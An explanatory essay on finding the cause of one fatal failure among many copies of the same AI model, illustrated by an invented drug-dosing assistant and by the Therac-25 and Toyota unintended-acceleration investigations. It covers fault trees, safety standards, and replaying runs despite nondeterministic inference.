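# Finding the cause of a single catastrophic failure among many copies of the same AI model

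## Five explanations for one failure

A widely used AI model runs as many copies, on different machines and for different people, all using the same learned numbers. If one copy causes a death and the others do not, investigators have to find out whether the cause lay in that copy and its circumstances or in something every copy shares. The answer determines whether it is safe to leave the rest running. This work is called AI forensics. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe it as investigation after an incident, to a standard that can withstand challenge in court or before a regulator, by people who rarely have access to the whole system. The field is young, and Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) report in *FALC* that many of the traces an AI system leaves behind have no established method of analysis. Car and aircraft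 investigators have dealt with rare failures in large fleets for much longer.

### An invented case

Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant that recommends drug doses. Its 10,000 copies have made about 10,000 recommendations each, or 100 million in total. One night a copy processes the record of a patient recovering from surgery and recommends 5 mg of an opioid painkiller instead of the correct 0.5 mg. A nurse gives the recommended dose and the patient dies. No other copy has made a fatal recommendation.

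The 10,000 copies make up the fleet. They should all share the same weights, which are the numbers (often many billions of them) that were fixed in training and define the model, and the same program code that does arithmetic with those weights. Each copy has its own context, which is everything the model reads before it answers, including the company's standing instructions, the patient's record, the dosing protocol that the software fetches from the hospital's files, and the output of a kidney-function calculator. Each also has copy-specific state, which is whatever sets it apart from the others regardless of the current request, such as stored memory, settings, the software build, or small add-on weights that adapt the model to one hospital. Each copy also runs on its own hardware.

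Staeves and colleagues point out that a good deal of other software surrounds a chatbot's model, though users tend to think they are dealing with the model directly. Some of this software checks and rewrites the input, while other parts supply memory and tools or filter the output. Companies also compress weights for deployment, so even weights that should be identical across copies may differ.

The copies differ, finally, in their random draws. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the computer combines the context with the weights and arrives at a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

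p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats until the answer is complete.

In the dosing case, the right answer begins with the token "0", followed by a decimal point and a "5". Suppose that for this patient's record, with T at 1, "0" has a probability close to 1 and "5" has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the model samples "5" first, the most likely next token is "mg", and the recommendation is ten times too high even though nothing has malfunctioned. The wrong digit is 10 billion times less likely than the right one at T = 0.5, but only about 316 times less likely at T = 2. A technician who mistakenly sets one copy's temperature to 2 therefore makes this overdose about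 300 times more likely than at T = 1, in that copy only.

### What could have gone wrong

A peculiar input is something rare in the context that led the model to the wrong answer. For example, the hospital's protocol may have read ".5 mg", and a scanner may have missed the decimal point.

Under the copy-specific state explanation, the copy failed because something about it was unusual before the request arrived, such as the wrong temperature setting, an outdated build, or a note in its memory left over from another patient.

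In a hardware fault, a chip computes a wrong number or a value stored in memory changes, so the correct weights and context produce a result that working hardware would not have produced.

Tampering means that somebody deliberately altered the weights, the software, the settings or the material in the context.

A shared flaw is a weakness that every copy has but that appears only under some conditions. For example, training might have left the model with a slight tendency to drop the leading zero when a record has a certain layout.

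The software draws tokens at random, so chance determined when the overdose happened and to whom. But the probability of 1 in 100,000 comes from the weights and the context, and any other sound copy with the same settings and context would compute the same figure. Bad luck is not a sixth explanation, because one of the five is still needed to explain why the overdose was possible. If the context and settings were ordinary, that explanation is the shared flaw.

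| Explanation | What it means for the other 9,999 copies | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peculiar input | At risk whenever a similar input reaches them | Whoever produced the input; also the developer, if the model should have coped with it |
| Copy-specific state | Safe, unless they have the same setting, build or memory | Whoever configures and maintains the copy |
| Hardware fault | Safe from this fault, though their own machines can develop others | The operator of the machine; the chip maker, if a batch is defective |
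| Tampering | Depends on whether the attacker reached one copy or the files from which all copies start | Security staff and police; the developer, if the shared files are in doubt |
| Shared flaw | All at risk now | The developer, who has to correct, restrict or withdraw the model, and the regulator |

If investigators mistake a shared flaw for a local fault, they repair one copy and leave 9,999 others that can kill in the same way. The opposite mistake deprives hospitals of a useful tool for a while, which may also harm patients, though probably fewer.

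Investigators can tell little from the overdose itself about which explanation is right. *An Analysis of ISO 26262 (2017)*, an early study of machine learning in car software, notes that learned components can have distinctive faults, such as faults in the training data, but that all of these lead to the same sort of failure, a wrong output for some input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise see the main difficulty as distinguishing causes that look alike from outside. Their list of causes consists mostly of attacks, but it includes, as a null hypothesis, "benign but harmful behavior", in which a model that works as built produces a harmful output without any attack. Starting with that hypothesis is sensible because it keeps investigators from assuming an attacker. However, the list omits hardware faults, so an investigator who worked only from it would never test the machine for them.

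### Trigger and weakness

More than one of the five explanations can be true at once. A trigger is the condition that set off the failure on this occasion, as distinct from the weakness it exposed. Suppose the scanned protocol lost its decimal point, and no copy of the model compares a protocol's dose with the usual range for the drug. The patient would have lived if the decimal point had been there or if the model had checked the dose. The hospital needs to correct the page, but even after it does, the developer's 9,999 remaining copies will repeat the next misprint.

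The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is a real example. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of them, and Feitelson, in a lecture on the case, counts six known accidents with massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two of them at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where the machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident. Two of the manufacturer's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the error, and suggested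 an electrical problem. An independent firm looked for one and found none, so the centre put the machine back into service. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

This time the operator remembered exactly what she had done, and after much effort she and the hospital's physicist reproduced the error. The overdose occurred only if the operator edited the prescription quickly. An engineer at the manufacturer tried to reproduce it the next day and failed until the physicist explained how fast one had to type. Once the software had marked data entry as complete, one routine no longer detected a change of beam type while another still acted on it, so the machine could end up with settings that did not match.

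An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started practising on it, because beginners edit in unusual ways, but separate protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. So a death requires a weakness, a trigger, and the absence of any safeguard that would have stopped the error. In the dosing case, that safeguard might be a pump that won't deliver 5 mg or a pharmacist who checks the dose.

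*The Therac-25 Incidents* also faults the manufacturer for readily accepting a microswitch failure as the cause of an earlier accident, in Hamilton, without adequate evidence. When a hospital in Yakima asked about a patient's burns, the company replied that the machine could not have caused them and argued that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. In fact, there had been. Even if the claim had been true, it would have been weak evidence, because a flaw that needs a rare trigger leaves most machines with a clean record. The maker of the dosing assistant could make the same argument about its 9,999 other copies, and judging how much their record is worth requires a calculation about the whole fleet.

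### How the car industry divides failures

Carmakers use three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), one issued jointly with the engineering society SAE, to help sort failures into categories. These categories are a good first guide, and the investigators of sudden acceleration in Toyotas had to consider several of them.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), includes two kinds of failure in the standard's scope, random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time in a part's life and follows a probability distribution, as the engineering guide *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* paraphrases it. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) adds that nobody can eliminate these faults, since all electronics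 eventually fail, and that engineers can only detect and possibly prevent them. A systematic failure has a definite cause that, in the standard's words, "can only be eliminated by a change of the design" or of something similar, such as the documentation. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of two parts of a program wrongly accessing the same variable at the same time, which is close to what happened in the Therac-25.

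ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards in systems where nothing has broken. The hazard comes from a functional insufficiency, meaning that either the specification was inadequate or the system does not perform well enough. The insufficiency does harm when a triggering condition activates it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) illustrates this with a detector that misses an obstacle. The triggering condition includes the obstacle and whatever made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an odd appearance. A miss in a single camera frame may do no harm, because the car can brake harder a moment later, but repeated misses can end in a collision.

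Attacks fall under neither standard. ISO's 2021 draft of ISO 21448 assigns them to ISO/SAE 21434, on vehicle cybersecurity.

Four of the five explanations fit these classes. A hardware fault is a random hardware failure if the part wore out or a stray particle disturbed it, but a systematic failure if the chip's design was defective. A peculiar input is a triggering condition, tampering is an attack, and a shared flaw is either a systematic failure or a functional insufficiency. The fifth explanation, copy-specific state, has no class of its own. The vocabulary of ISO 26262 includes vehicle-specific parameters, and a wrong value in one would presumably count as a systematic failure confined to one car. It is less clear how to classify a memory that a copy has built up in use.

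Learned models also make it harder to distinguish a systematic failure from a functional insufficiency. ISO 26262 treats the intended function as safe and deals with departures from it, but a model that learned dosing from examples has no written rule for each patient to depart from. The 2021 draft acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but justifies the separate standard on the ground that the remedies differ. Czarnecki and Kuwajima judge that ISO 26262 does not adequately cover the insufficiencies of AI components. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends both standards to AI in vehicles, has an annex on the gaps that machine learning exposes in ISO 26262. Its catalogue entry still lists output insufficiencies separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors, but the distinction between insufficiencies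 and systematic errors matters less to an investigator than the fact that both are in every copy.

Randomness is the harder problem. Khlaaf argues that the failures of learned models are systematic, like those of other software, and that techniques which assume random failures of parts are therefore the wrong way to measure their safety. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, agrees that the failures are systematic but computes a failure probability all the same. A model that no longer learns gives the same response to the same input every time, so it is always right or always wrong on that input. Its failures look random only because inputs arrive at random:

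Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(x) · e(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x, Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. This seems to answer most of Khlaaf's objection, as long as the rate is taken to hold only for a particular mix of inputs. If the dosing assistant is moved from adult wards to a children's hospital, the rate may change even though the model's weights stay the same.

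Pai's account omits sampling. When the software draws tokens at random, e(x) can take any value between 0 and 1, and two different flaws can produce the same record. A certain kind of patient file might always lead to the overdose but turn up only once in 100 million requests, or every request might have a 1 in 100 million chance of leading to it. If investigators run the fatal file again on a sound copy, the overdose will recur immediately with the first flaw but almost certainly not with the second.

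## How investigators looked for the cause of sudden acceleration in Toyotas

Between 2000 and early 2010, American drivers filed thousands of reports of unintended acceleration, nearly a third of them about Toyotas. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, traced some of these incidents to floor mats and sticking pedals. Witnesses at congressional hearings suspected the electronics, so in March 2010 NHTSA brought in engineers from NASA. The two agencies found no electronic cause and published their findings together, in NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) and NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011). In 2013, however, an Oklahoma jury decided that Toyota's software had caused a fatal crash.

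The mechanical cases were easier. In August 2009 a Lexus ES350 on loan from a dealer went out of control near San Diego, and four people died. NHTSA's investigators found a floor mat, made for a different model, which the fire after the crash had melted onto the accelerator pedal. Another customer had reported the same problem in that car three days earlier. The wrong mat was the trigger and was specific to that car, but many Toyotas had a pedal whose shape made trapping more likely. Removing the mat would have left that weakness in the rest of the fleet. The company recalled 3.8 million vehicles to reshape or replace the pedal.

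### The complaints

NHTSA, the regulator, accepts complaints from any owner. Between January 2000 and 5 March 2010 it received 426,911, about all makes and all kinds of problems. A keyword search picked out 19,269, which staff read one by one. NASA counted 9,698 complaints about unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas; NHTSA's total was 9,701. The term covers any acceleration the driver did not intend, so the count includes engines that idled a little fast as well as cars that accelerated at full throttle.

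Drivers reported sudden acceleration roughly once per 100,000 vehicles a year, or once per 1.4 billion miles. Toyota told NASA that it had done 35 million miles of system testing between 2005 and 2010. At the reported rate, the expected number of incidents over that distance is 35/1,400 = 0.025. Even if only one driver in ten filed a report, the expected number would be 0.25, so a clean test record was very weak evidence that the cars had no defect.

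The number of complaints was a poor guide to the number of incidents. NHTSA found that 71% of the Toyota complaints arrived after the company announced the floor-mat recall in October 2009, and 43% arrived in February and March 2010 alone, around the time of the hearings. Complaints about other makes rose too. Over the decade, people filed 64% of complaints within a month of the incident, but in early 2010 a quarter of the complaints about unintended acceleration concerned incidents more than a year old. NHTSA received 11 complaints about fatal incidents in the ten years before the recall and another 39 in the five months after it. By the end of 2010 it had 75, but 22 of them involved cars without an electronic throttle, so the suspected system cannot have caused those incidents.

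NASA tried to use the counts anyway, by checking whether complaints rose when each Toyota model changed from a cable to an electronic throttle. Complaints rose slightly for some models, fell slightly for some, and stayed the same for others. The engineers judged that such figures could suggest symptoms to look for but could not give reliable rates. The maker of the dosing assistant would face the same difficulty, because hospitals would search their old records once newspapers had reported the death. The company could learn little from the resulting increase in reports about whether the model had become more dangerous.

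Drivers' descriptions were more useful. NHTSA could work out the starting speed in 5,512 of the complaints. In 69% of these, the car had been stationary or travelling below 15 mph, often while parking. Many drivers insisted they had been pressing the brake, but in tests the brakes of a Camry in working order held the car against full engine power. NHTSA therefore suspected that most of these drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

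NASA's engineers and the regulator's staff sorted the 831 complaints about Camrys with electronic throttles by how far the throttle would have had to open to produce what the driver described. In more than half, it would have had to open over 25 degrees above idle, enough to make the car hard to stop if the driver pumped the brakes and used up the vacuum that assists them. The typical event lasted from seconds to minutes, left no damage and no diagnostic trouble code (which a car's computer stores when it detects a problem), and did not happen again.

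### Working down a fault tree

NASA's engineers began by assuming that the electronics had a flaw. They first had to decide whether to look for a design flaw, which every car would share, or a manufacturing flaw, which would affect only some batches. They found no Toyota that would repeat a large acceleration, and the complaints came from cars with different pedals, throttles and engine computers, so they studied the design instead of manufacturing, focusing on the 2005 Camry. If one car had repeated the fault, they would have looked into how its parts were made.

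In these cars, two sensors on the accelerator pedal each send a voltage to the engine computer. The main processor uses these voltages to calculate how far to open the throttle, and a motor opens it. A second processor monitors the first. If the two voltages are inconsistent with each other, the computer stores a trouble code, lights a warning lamp and enters a "limp home" mode, which normally keeps the throttle within about 15 degrees of idle. If either sensor indicates that the pedal is released, the computer cuts the fuel whenever the engine exceeds 2,500 revolutions per minute, however far the throttle is open.

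A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the event to be explained and works down through its possible causes. At an "or" gate, any one of the causes below is enough. At an "and" gate, all of them must occur together. For rare and independent causes A and B,

P(A or B) ≈ P(A) + P(B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

so each safeguard that has to fail as well makes a branch much less likely. For example, a throttle that jams open while the driver's foot is off the pedal produces a runaway engine only if the fuel cut fails too.

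The engineers then looked for failures that would open the throttle wide and leave no trouble code, since that was what the complaints described. They ruled out most branches because the computer would have detected the fault or because the fault could open the throttle by only a few degrees, which left two possibilities. In one, both pedal sensors fail and produce voltages like those of a pressed pedal. In the other, the main processor's software opens the throttle by itself while still managing fuel and ignition properly and without triggering the monitoring processor.

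This is an efficient way to search a complicated system, and it would suit an AI system that has several layers of checks. But the method depends on an accurate description of the safeguards. If engineers rule out a branch because of a safeguard that the product lacks, no later step is likely to bring that branch back.

### Six cars and a tin whisker

The regulator bought six cars from people who had complained. NASA tested the cars' circuits for the stray electrical connections that the pedal-sensor branch required and found none. The team also exposed the cars to electromagnetic interference well above the levels used for certification. In some tests the engine slowed or stalled, but it never sped up.

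Another complainant's car had stored a trouble code. When the engineers took its pedal apart, they found a tin whisker, a thin crystal that sometimes grows out of tin plating and conducts electricity. It connected the two sensor signals through a resistance of 248 ohms. Tests on a Camry with the same short circuit showed that the effect depended on when the short formed. If it formed while someone was driving, the car stored a code and went into limp-home mode. If it formed while the car was off, and the driver started the engine with the pedal partly pressed, no code appeared. Pressing the pedal slowly then produced a jumpy response and could open the throttle fully. If a mechanic cleared the codes or disconnected the battery, the codes did not come back, even though the short was still there.

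In all of these tests the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal, so the whisker alone could not explain a runaway car, but it was one of the two faults that the branch required. The engineers also found whiskers in similar places in pedals that had not failed, so the weakness was common to that type of pedal. Whether a particular car had trouble depended on where its whiskers grew.

To judge whether pairs of faults were causing the accelerations, both agencies looked for near misses. The two faults had to fall within narrow ranges of resistance and occur in the right order, and otherwise the computer would detect them. Suppose that a fraction q of such faults escapes detection and that N of them cause a runaway. Garages should then see about

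N(1 − q)/q

that did not escape. Camry owners had reported 305 large accelerations within the first 36,000 miles, the usual warranty period. If q were 1 in 100, there should have been about 30,000 detected faults over the same mileage. NASA found 249 warranty repairs with pedal codes, among 3.4 million Camrys. The timing did not fit either. Reports of large accelerations were most common in the first 10,000 miles, whereas codes from the older type of pedal sensor became more frequent as the cars aged.

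This is strong evidence against the pedal sensors, and investigators could get it without access to any car that had accelerated out of control. It counts against a software cause only if milder forms of the software failure would also have set trouble codes.

NASA examined more than 280,000 lines of code from the 2005 Camry. The team used programs that scan code for errors without running it, and a model checker, which explores the sequences of steps that a simplified version of the software can take. They also built simulations of the throttle functions and compared them with test benches and real cars. They found no way for the software to cause a large throttle opening, but they couldn't observe the inside of the engine computer as it ran.

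### What the crash recorders held

The regulator, NHTSA, also had evidence from event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash. In newer Toyotas, the data included the car's speed, the accelerator pedal's voltage and whether the brake-light switch was on. NHTSA received its first device for reading Toyota's recorders in March 2010. It was a prototype and some people disputed its output, so staff compared its readings with those of independent instruments on a test track. By early August they had inspected 58 vehicles from crashes blamed on unintended acceleration.

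| Finding | Vehicles |
| --- | --- |
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not a case of unintended acceleration after all | 12 |
| Floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal | 1 |
| Driver most likely pressed the wrong pedal | 39 |
| Total | 58 |

In 29 of the 39 cases the recorder showed no braking, and in another six it showed braking only in the last second or so. Pressure on the accelerator was steady or increasing in 35 of the cases.

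A fault that imitated a pressed pedal would presumably have made the recorder store a pressed pedal too, so this evidence has a gap. But the brake-light switch gives a separate reading. If the 29 drivers had braked, the switch or the recorder in each car would also have had to fail in the same few seconds. A more serious limitation is that the regulator chose cars whose recorders stored data from before the crash. The recorder in the 2005 Camry did not, according to NASA, and the 2002 to 2006 Camrys had drawn most of the Camry complaints.

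### NASA's conclusion and how officials reported it

NASA concluded that its tests had not proved that the electronics caused the large throttle openings, but that this "does not mean it could not occur". It also did not find the electronics to be "a likely cause of large throttle openings as described in the VOQs" (the complaints). The engineers wrote that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a system free of errors, so the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

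NASA had said that, with the tools it used, it found no flaws in the code that would cause unintended acceleration. NHTSA, the regulator, was less careful and left out that limit when it summarized the finding. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) quotes Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood as announcing that "the verdict is in".

### Bookout v. Toyota

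In September 2007, a 2005 Camry took a highway exit ramp in Oklahoma and failed to stop. The crash injured the driver, Ms Bookout, and killed her passenger. The court ruled against Toyota on 24 October 2013 (Dunn, *Toyota's killer firmware*, 2013). According to an account by the plaintiffs' software expert, republished by Benjaminson (2014), the jury awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", and the company settled before punitive damages were decided.

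*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for Barr's expert testimony, describes what a team found in about 18 months with Toyota's source code. The main processor ran 24 tasks, small programs that take turns. One of them, called Task X in the slides, read the accelerator pedal several times a second and stored a throttle angle in memory. A separate task drove the motor to that angle. The operating system kept a table with one bit for each task, and a task stopped running if its bit changed from 1 to 0. If Task X stopped this way, the other task kept holding the throttle at the last angle, and the accelerator pedal no longer had any effect.

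Several safeguards should have prevented this or caught it. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit, but Barr testified that the main processor's memory had no error correction. Toyota's software kept second copies of many important variables, but not of the task table or the throttle angle. A watchdog timer, which restarts a computer unless the software regularly checks in, could not detect the death of most tasks. Task X also contained all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described and the code that produced most of the diagnostic trouble codes, so its death would disable those too. In one test, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph went past 90 mph after Task X died, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds.

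If this is right, the near-miss argument does not apply to the software. Having few trouble codes is evidence of few faults only if the program that records the codes keeps running when a fault occurs. The dosing assistant's log would have the same weakness if the program that produced the recommendations also wrote the log, because the failure being investigated could also stop the logging.

Barr also claimed that Toyota had wrongly told NASA that the main processor's memory had error correction and that the software never used more than 41% of its stack, the area of memory in which a program keeps track of unfinished steps. Barr calculated a maximum of 94%, not counting functions that call themselves, which can use an unpredictable amount more. A stack that outgrows its space overwrites the memory next to it, which in this computer included the operating system's data.

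The first claim fits NASA's own account, in which NASA states that both processors had memory error correction and relies on it to dismiss the theory that cosmic rays were flipping bits. If the 2005 Camry had no such protection, the engineers ruled out part of the fault tree because of a safeguard that did not exist. Koopman, who also testified for the plaintiffs, makes the same point and adds that NASA did not analyse the monitoring chip's software, but neither point shows that a bit flipped in the Bookout car. Ladkin (2013), in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, also understood from the testimony that the board lacked error correction, but complained of still having no clear idea what the code review had identified.

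On that point Barr argued by elimination. There was no sign of a trapped floor mat, inspectors had found nothing mechanically wrong, an eyewitness described an alert driver who was using the brakes, and another expert calculated that the car should have stopped in a shorter distance with the throttle closed. Barr conceded in his slides that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He blamed Toyota's design, which "deletes" the evidence because after a restart the engine runs normally and the computer has logged no error. He concluded that the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not, which is all a civil court requires. In a post included in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr went further, writing that the team had found what NASA had looked for and missed.

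### Where the driver's foot was

In December 2016 an engineer who had studied the published testimony replied that the theory could not explain this crash. The critic had not seen Toyota's code and had since worked for several carmakers, but the argument can be checked step by step. It relies on a safeguard in the monitoring chip called the brake echo check. If Task X has stopped running and the driver presses or releases the brake, the check detects an inconsistency. About 200 milliseconds later it closes the throttle to idle, so the brakes can stop the car, and about three seconds after that it stalls the engine.

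Suppose first that the driver's foot was on the accelerator when Task X died. She would then have moved it to the brake, and the echo check would have closed the throttle.

If her foot was already on the brake, she must have lifted it off the accelerator first. Task X seems to have run every 8 milliseconds, so it would have registered the released pedal and set the throttle to idle before her foot reached the brake. When Task X died, the throttle would have stayed at idle.

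If her foot was on neither pedal, the throttle would again have been at idle, unless Task X died in the few milliseconds between when she released the accelerator and when the task was next due to run. In that case, the echo check would have acted when she braked. She had also slowed down to take the exit, and the ramp was about 1,000 feet long, so the throttle was probably at idle when the trouble began.

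Barr maintained that the echo check was unreliable, but at the trial gave no specific reason why it would fail, and it had worked as designed in the tests discussed there. Barr answered that tests could cover very little, because 24 tasks can be live or dead in 2^24, or about 16.8 million, combinations, and each task can die in thousands of different situations. That is true, but it shows only that the check might have failed.

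Barr's slides give a better answer, which is that memory corruption could also have changed the stored throttle angle. The argument from foot position assumes that the throttle stays at the last angle Task X set. If the throttle opened through corruption while the driver was already braking, the echo check would not act until she took her foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car. A driver who pumped the brakes without fully releasing them would lose vacuum assistance and never trigger the check. This explanation fits the crash, but one flipped bit in the task table would not also change the throttle angle. Something would have had to corrupt both places, such as a software error that overwrote a larger stretch of memory.

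### Whether a fault can happen and whether it did

The tests with Task X showed that a Camry could accelerate without a command from the driver and without setting off its safeguards. That was a good reason to correct every car with the same design, but the tests did not show how often the fault occurred on the road or whether it had occurred on that ramp. Engineers also made a car accelerate in the laboratory by introducing two faults in the pedal sensors, but neither agency found a customer's car that had both.

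Showing that a fault did happen takes evidence that would look different if something else had been the cause. Let S be a software failure, D a driver who pressed the wrong pedal, and E the evidence. Then

P(S | E)/P(D | E) = P(S)/P(D) × P(E | S)/P(E | D)

The last fraction measures how far the evidence favours one explanation over the other. Suppose the evidence E is that the car stored no trouble code and the engine ran normally after a restart. A driver's mistake would produce this evidence, and if Barr was right about Task X, the task's death would too. The fraction is then close to 1, so the missing code supports neither Toyota's claim that the software worked nor the plaintiffs' claim that it failed.

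The floor mat in the San Diego crash was much better evidence, because a mat melted onto the pedal is hard to explain unless the mat was holding the pedal down. The whisker was also good evidence, because it was in the pedal that had malfunctioned. For the Bookout crash, the eyewitness account and the stopping distance favoured an open throttle, but both could be disputed.

A few seconds of data on the brake, accelerator pedal and throttle would have settled much of the dispute over the cause. NASA had noted that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool could capture the state of the software before a sudden acceleration, and NHTSA said in 2011 that it would consider new rules for recorders. The 2005 Camry's recorder kept no data from before a crash, so the jury had to decide without knowing which pedal the driver had pressed or whether Task X was still running.

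## Running the failure again from its records

Investigators of an AI failure can use replay, which means running the model again from the recorded input, state and settings to see whether the failure recurs. They can load the same weights on another machine, give the model the same context, and repeat this thousands of times without endangering a patient. This may make their work easier than that of NASA's engineers, who never found a Toyota that would repeat a large acceleration and so had to argue from the design.

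Replay is also better evidence than an opinion formed by reading the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, criticize the common practice of having a person or a language model read the record of a failure and name the cause. A reader cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence. If the log of the fatal recommendation contains a stray note about another patient, most readers will blame the note. Running the model again without the note shows whether it still recommends the overdose.

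### Restoring one thing at a time

Investigators start with as little of the original situation as possible by giving the recorded request to a fresh copy on a different machine. This copy has the official weights, the standard settings and software build, and an empty memory. The request includes the patient's record, the protocol as the software fetched it that night and the calculator's result, but nothing from the failed copy's memory. Next they give the fresh copy the failed copy's memory, settings and add-on weights. Then they install the software build the failed copy was running, and finally they run everything on the original machine.

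| Restored so far | What a first recurrence here suggests | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input, on a fresh copy | A peculiar input or a shared flaw | Which of the two it is, and whether somebody tampered with the input or with the files from which all copies start |
| Also the memory, settings and add-on weights | Copy-specific state | Whether a mistake or an attacker produced that state, and how many other copies have it |
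| Also the software build | A fault in that build, including the way it compresses the weights or does arithmetic | Whether somebody altered the build, and where else it is running |
| Also the original machine | A lasting hardware fault, or a damaged or altered file on that machine | Which of these it is; the cryptographic hash of the weights file will show whether the file has changed |
| Everything, but the failure never recurs | A rare random draw, a passing hardware disturbance, or a condition missing from the records | Nearly everything |

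If the failure recurs on the fresh copy, the other 9,999 copies can fail in the same way, which makes this the most urgent result. Investigators can then edit the input piece by piece to find the trigger.

The order in which investigators restore the original conditions can mislead them. Suppose the overdose needs both an outdated build and a leftover note in memory. If they restore the memory first, the overdose will recur only when they install the old build, and they may blame the build alone. So after the overdose recurs, they should remove the restored conditions one at a time. If it stops when they clear the memory, the note mattered too.

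One run at each step is rarely enough, so investigators have to compare failure rates over many runs. In the earlier example, a technician set the temperature to 2 instead of 1. The fresh copy recommends the overdose once in 100,000 runs at the right setting, and restoring the wrong setting raises this to about once in 317. A single run at either setting will almost certainly produce the correct dose, but a thousand runs at each should produce about three overdoses at the wrong setting and none at the right one.

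Investigators who can see the model's internal scores can often read the probability of "5" from a single pass instead of counting answers. This works when the failure depends on one token. If a long answer can go wrong in many different ways, they have to generate many answers and count the failures.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

Random sampling is the most obvious reason a rerun may give a different answer. Setting the temperature to 0 removes it, because the software then always takes the token with the highest score. But commercial AI services still give varying answers at temperature 0.

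The rest of the variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model with a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

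Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the varying order to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can change because of other people's requests. Many engineers used to think the order varied because the many cores working at once on a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times. The paper disputes this, since multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on one chip gives exactly the same result every time.

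The lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the usual software and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 seconds after the lab improved one of them.

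Rounding differences are tiny and change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. In the dosing case, "0" is 100,000 times more likely than "5", so at a temperature of 1 its score is higher by ln(100,000), or about 11.5. Ordinary rounding won't close that gap. But if the model writes out its reasoning before it recommends a dose, rounding could decide a near-tie hundreds of tokens earlier and change the reasoning that follows. Some models also route each token through only a few of their internal parts, called experts, and the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

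Later work has reduced the slowdown from making answers repeatable, but repeatable answers are still not standard. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that kernels designed for repeatability cut the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. Its system keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size instead, which makes it 15% to 324% faster than the slower kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a repeatable answer can slow its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why operators mostly use repeatable modes for debugging and verification.

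The existing repeatable modes also fail with some models. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations gave identical scores in every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test, including one that processed a long prompt in pieces of different sizes. The team's own system, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons but is slower than the ordinary modes.

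The copy that failed was therefore probably running in a mode whose rounding nobody can reproduce exactly. Investigators can use a repeatable mode for their own runs to compare the steps more cleanly, but the rounding will differ from that on the night of the death. Even CoRun's guarantee holds only for the same hardware, kernel versions and number formats, which is one reason to restore the original build and machine.

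### Checking the recorded answer against its random seed

Investigators can do much better if the log contains the random seed, the number from which the software generated its random draws. Many serving programs pick a token by adding a random number to each score and taking the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest z(i) + T × g(i)

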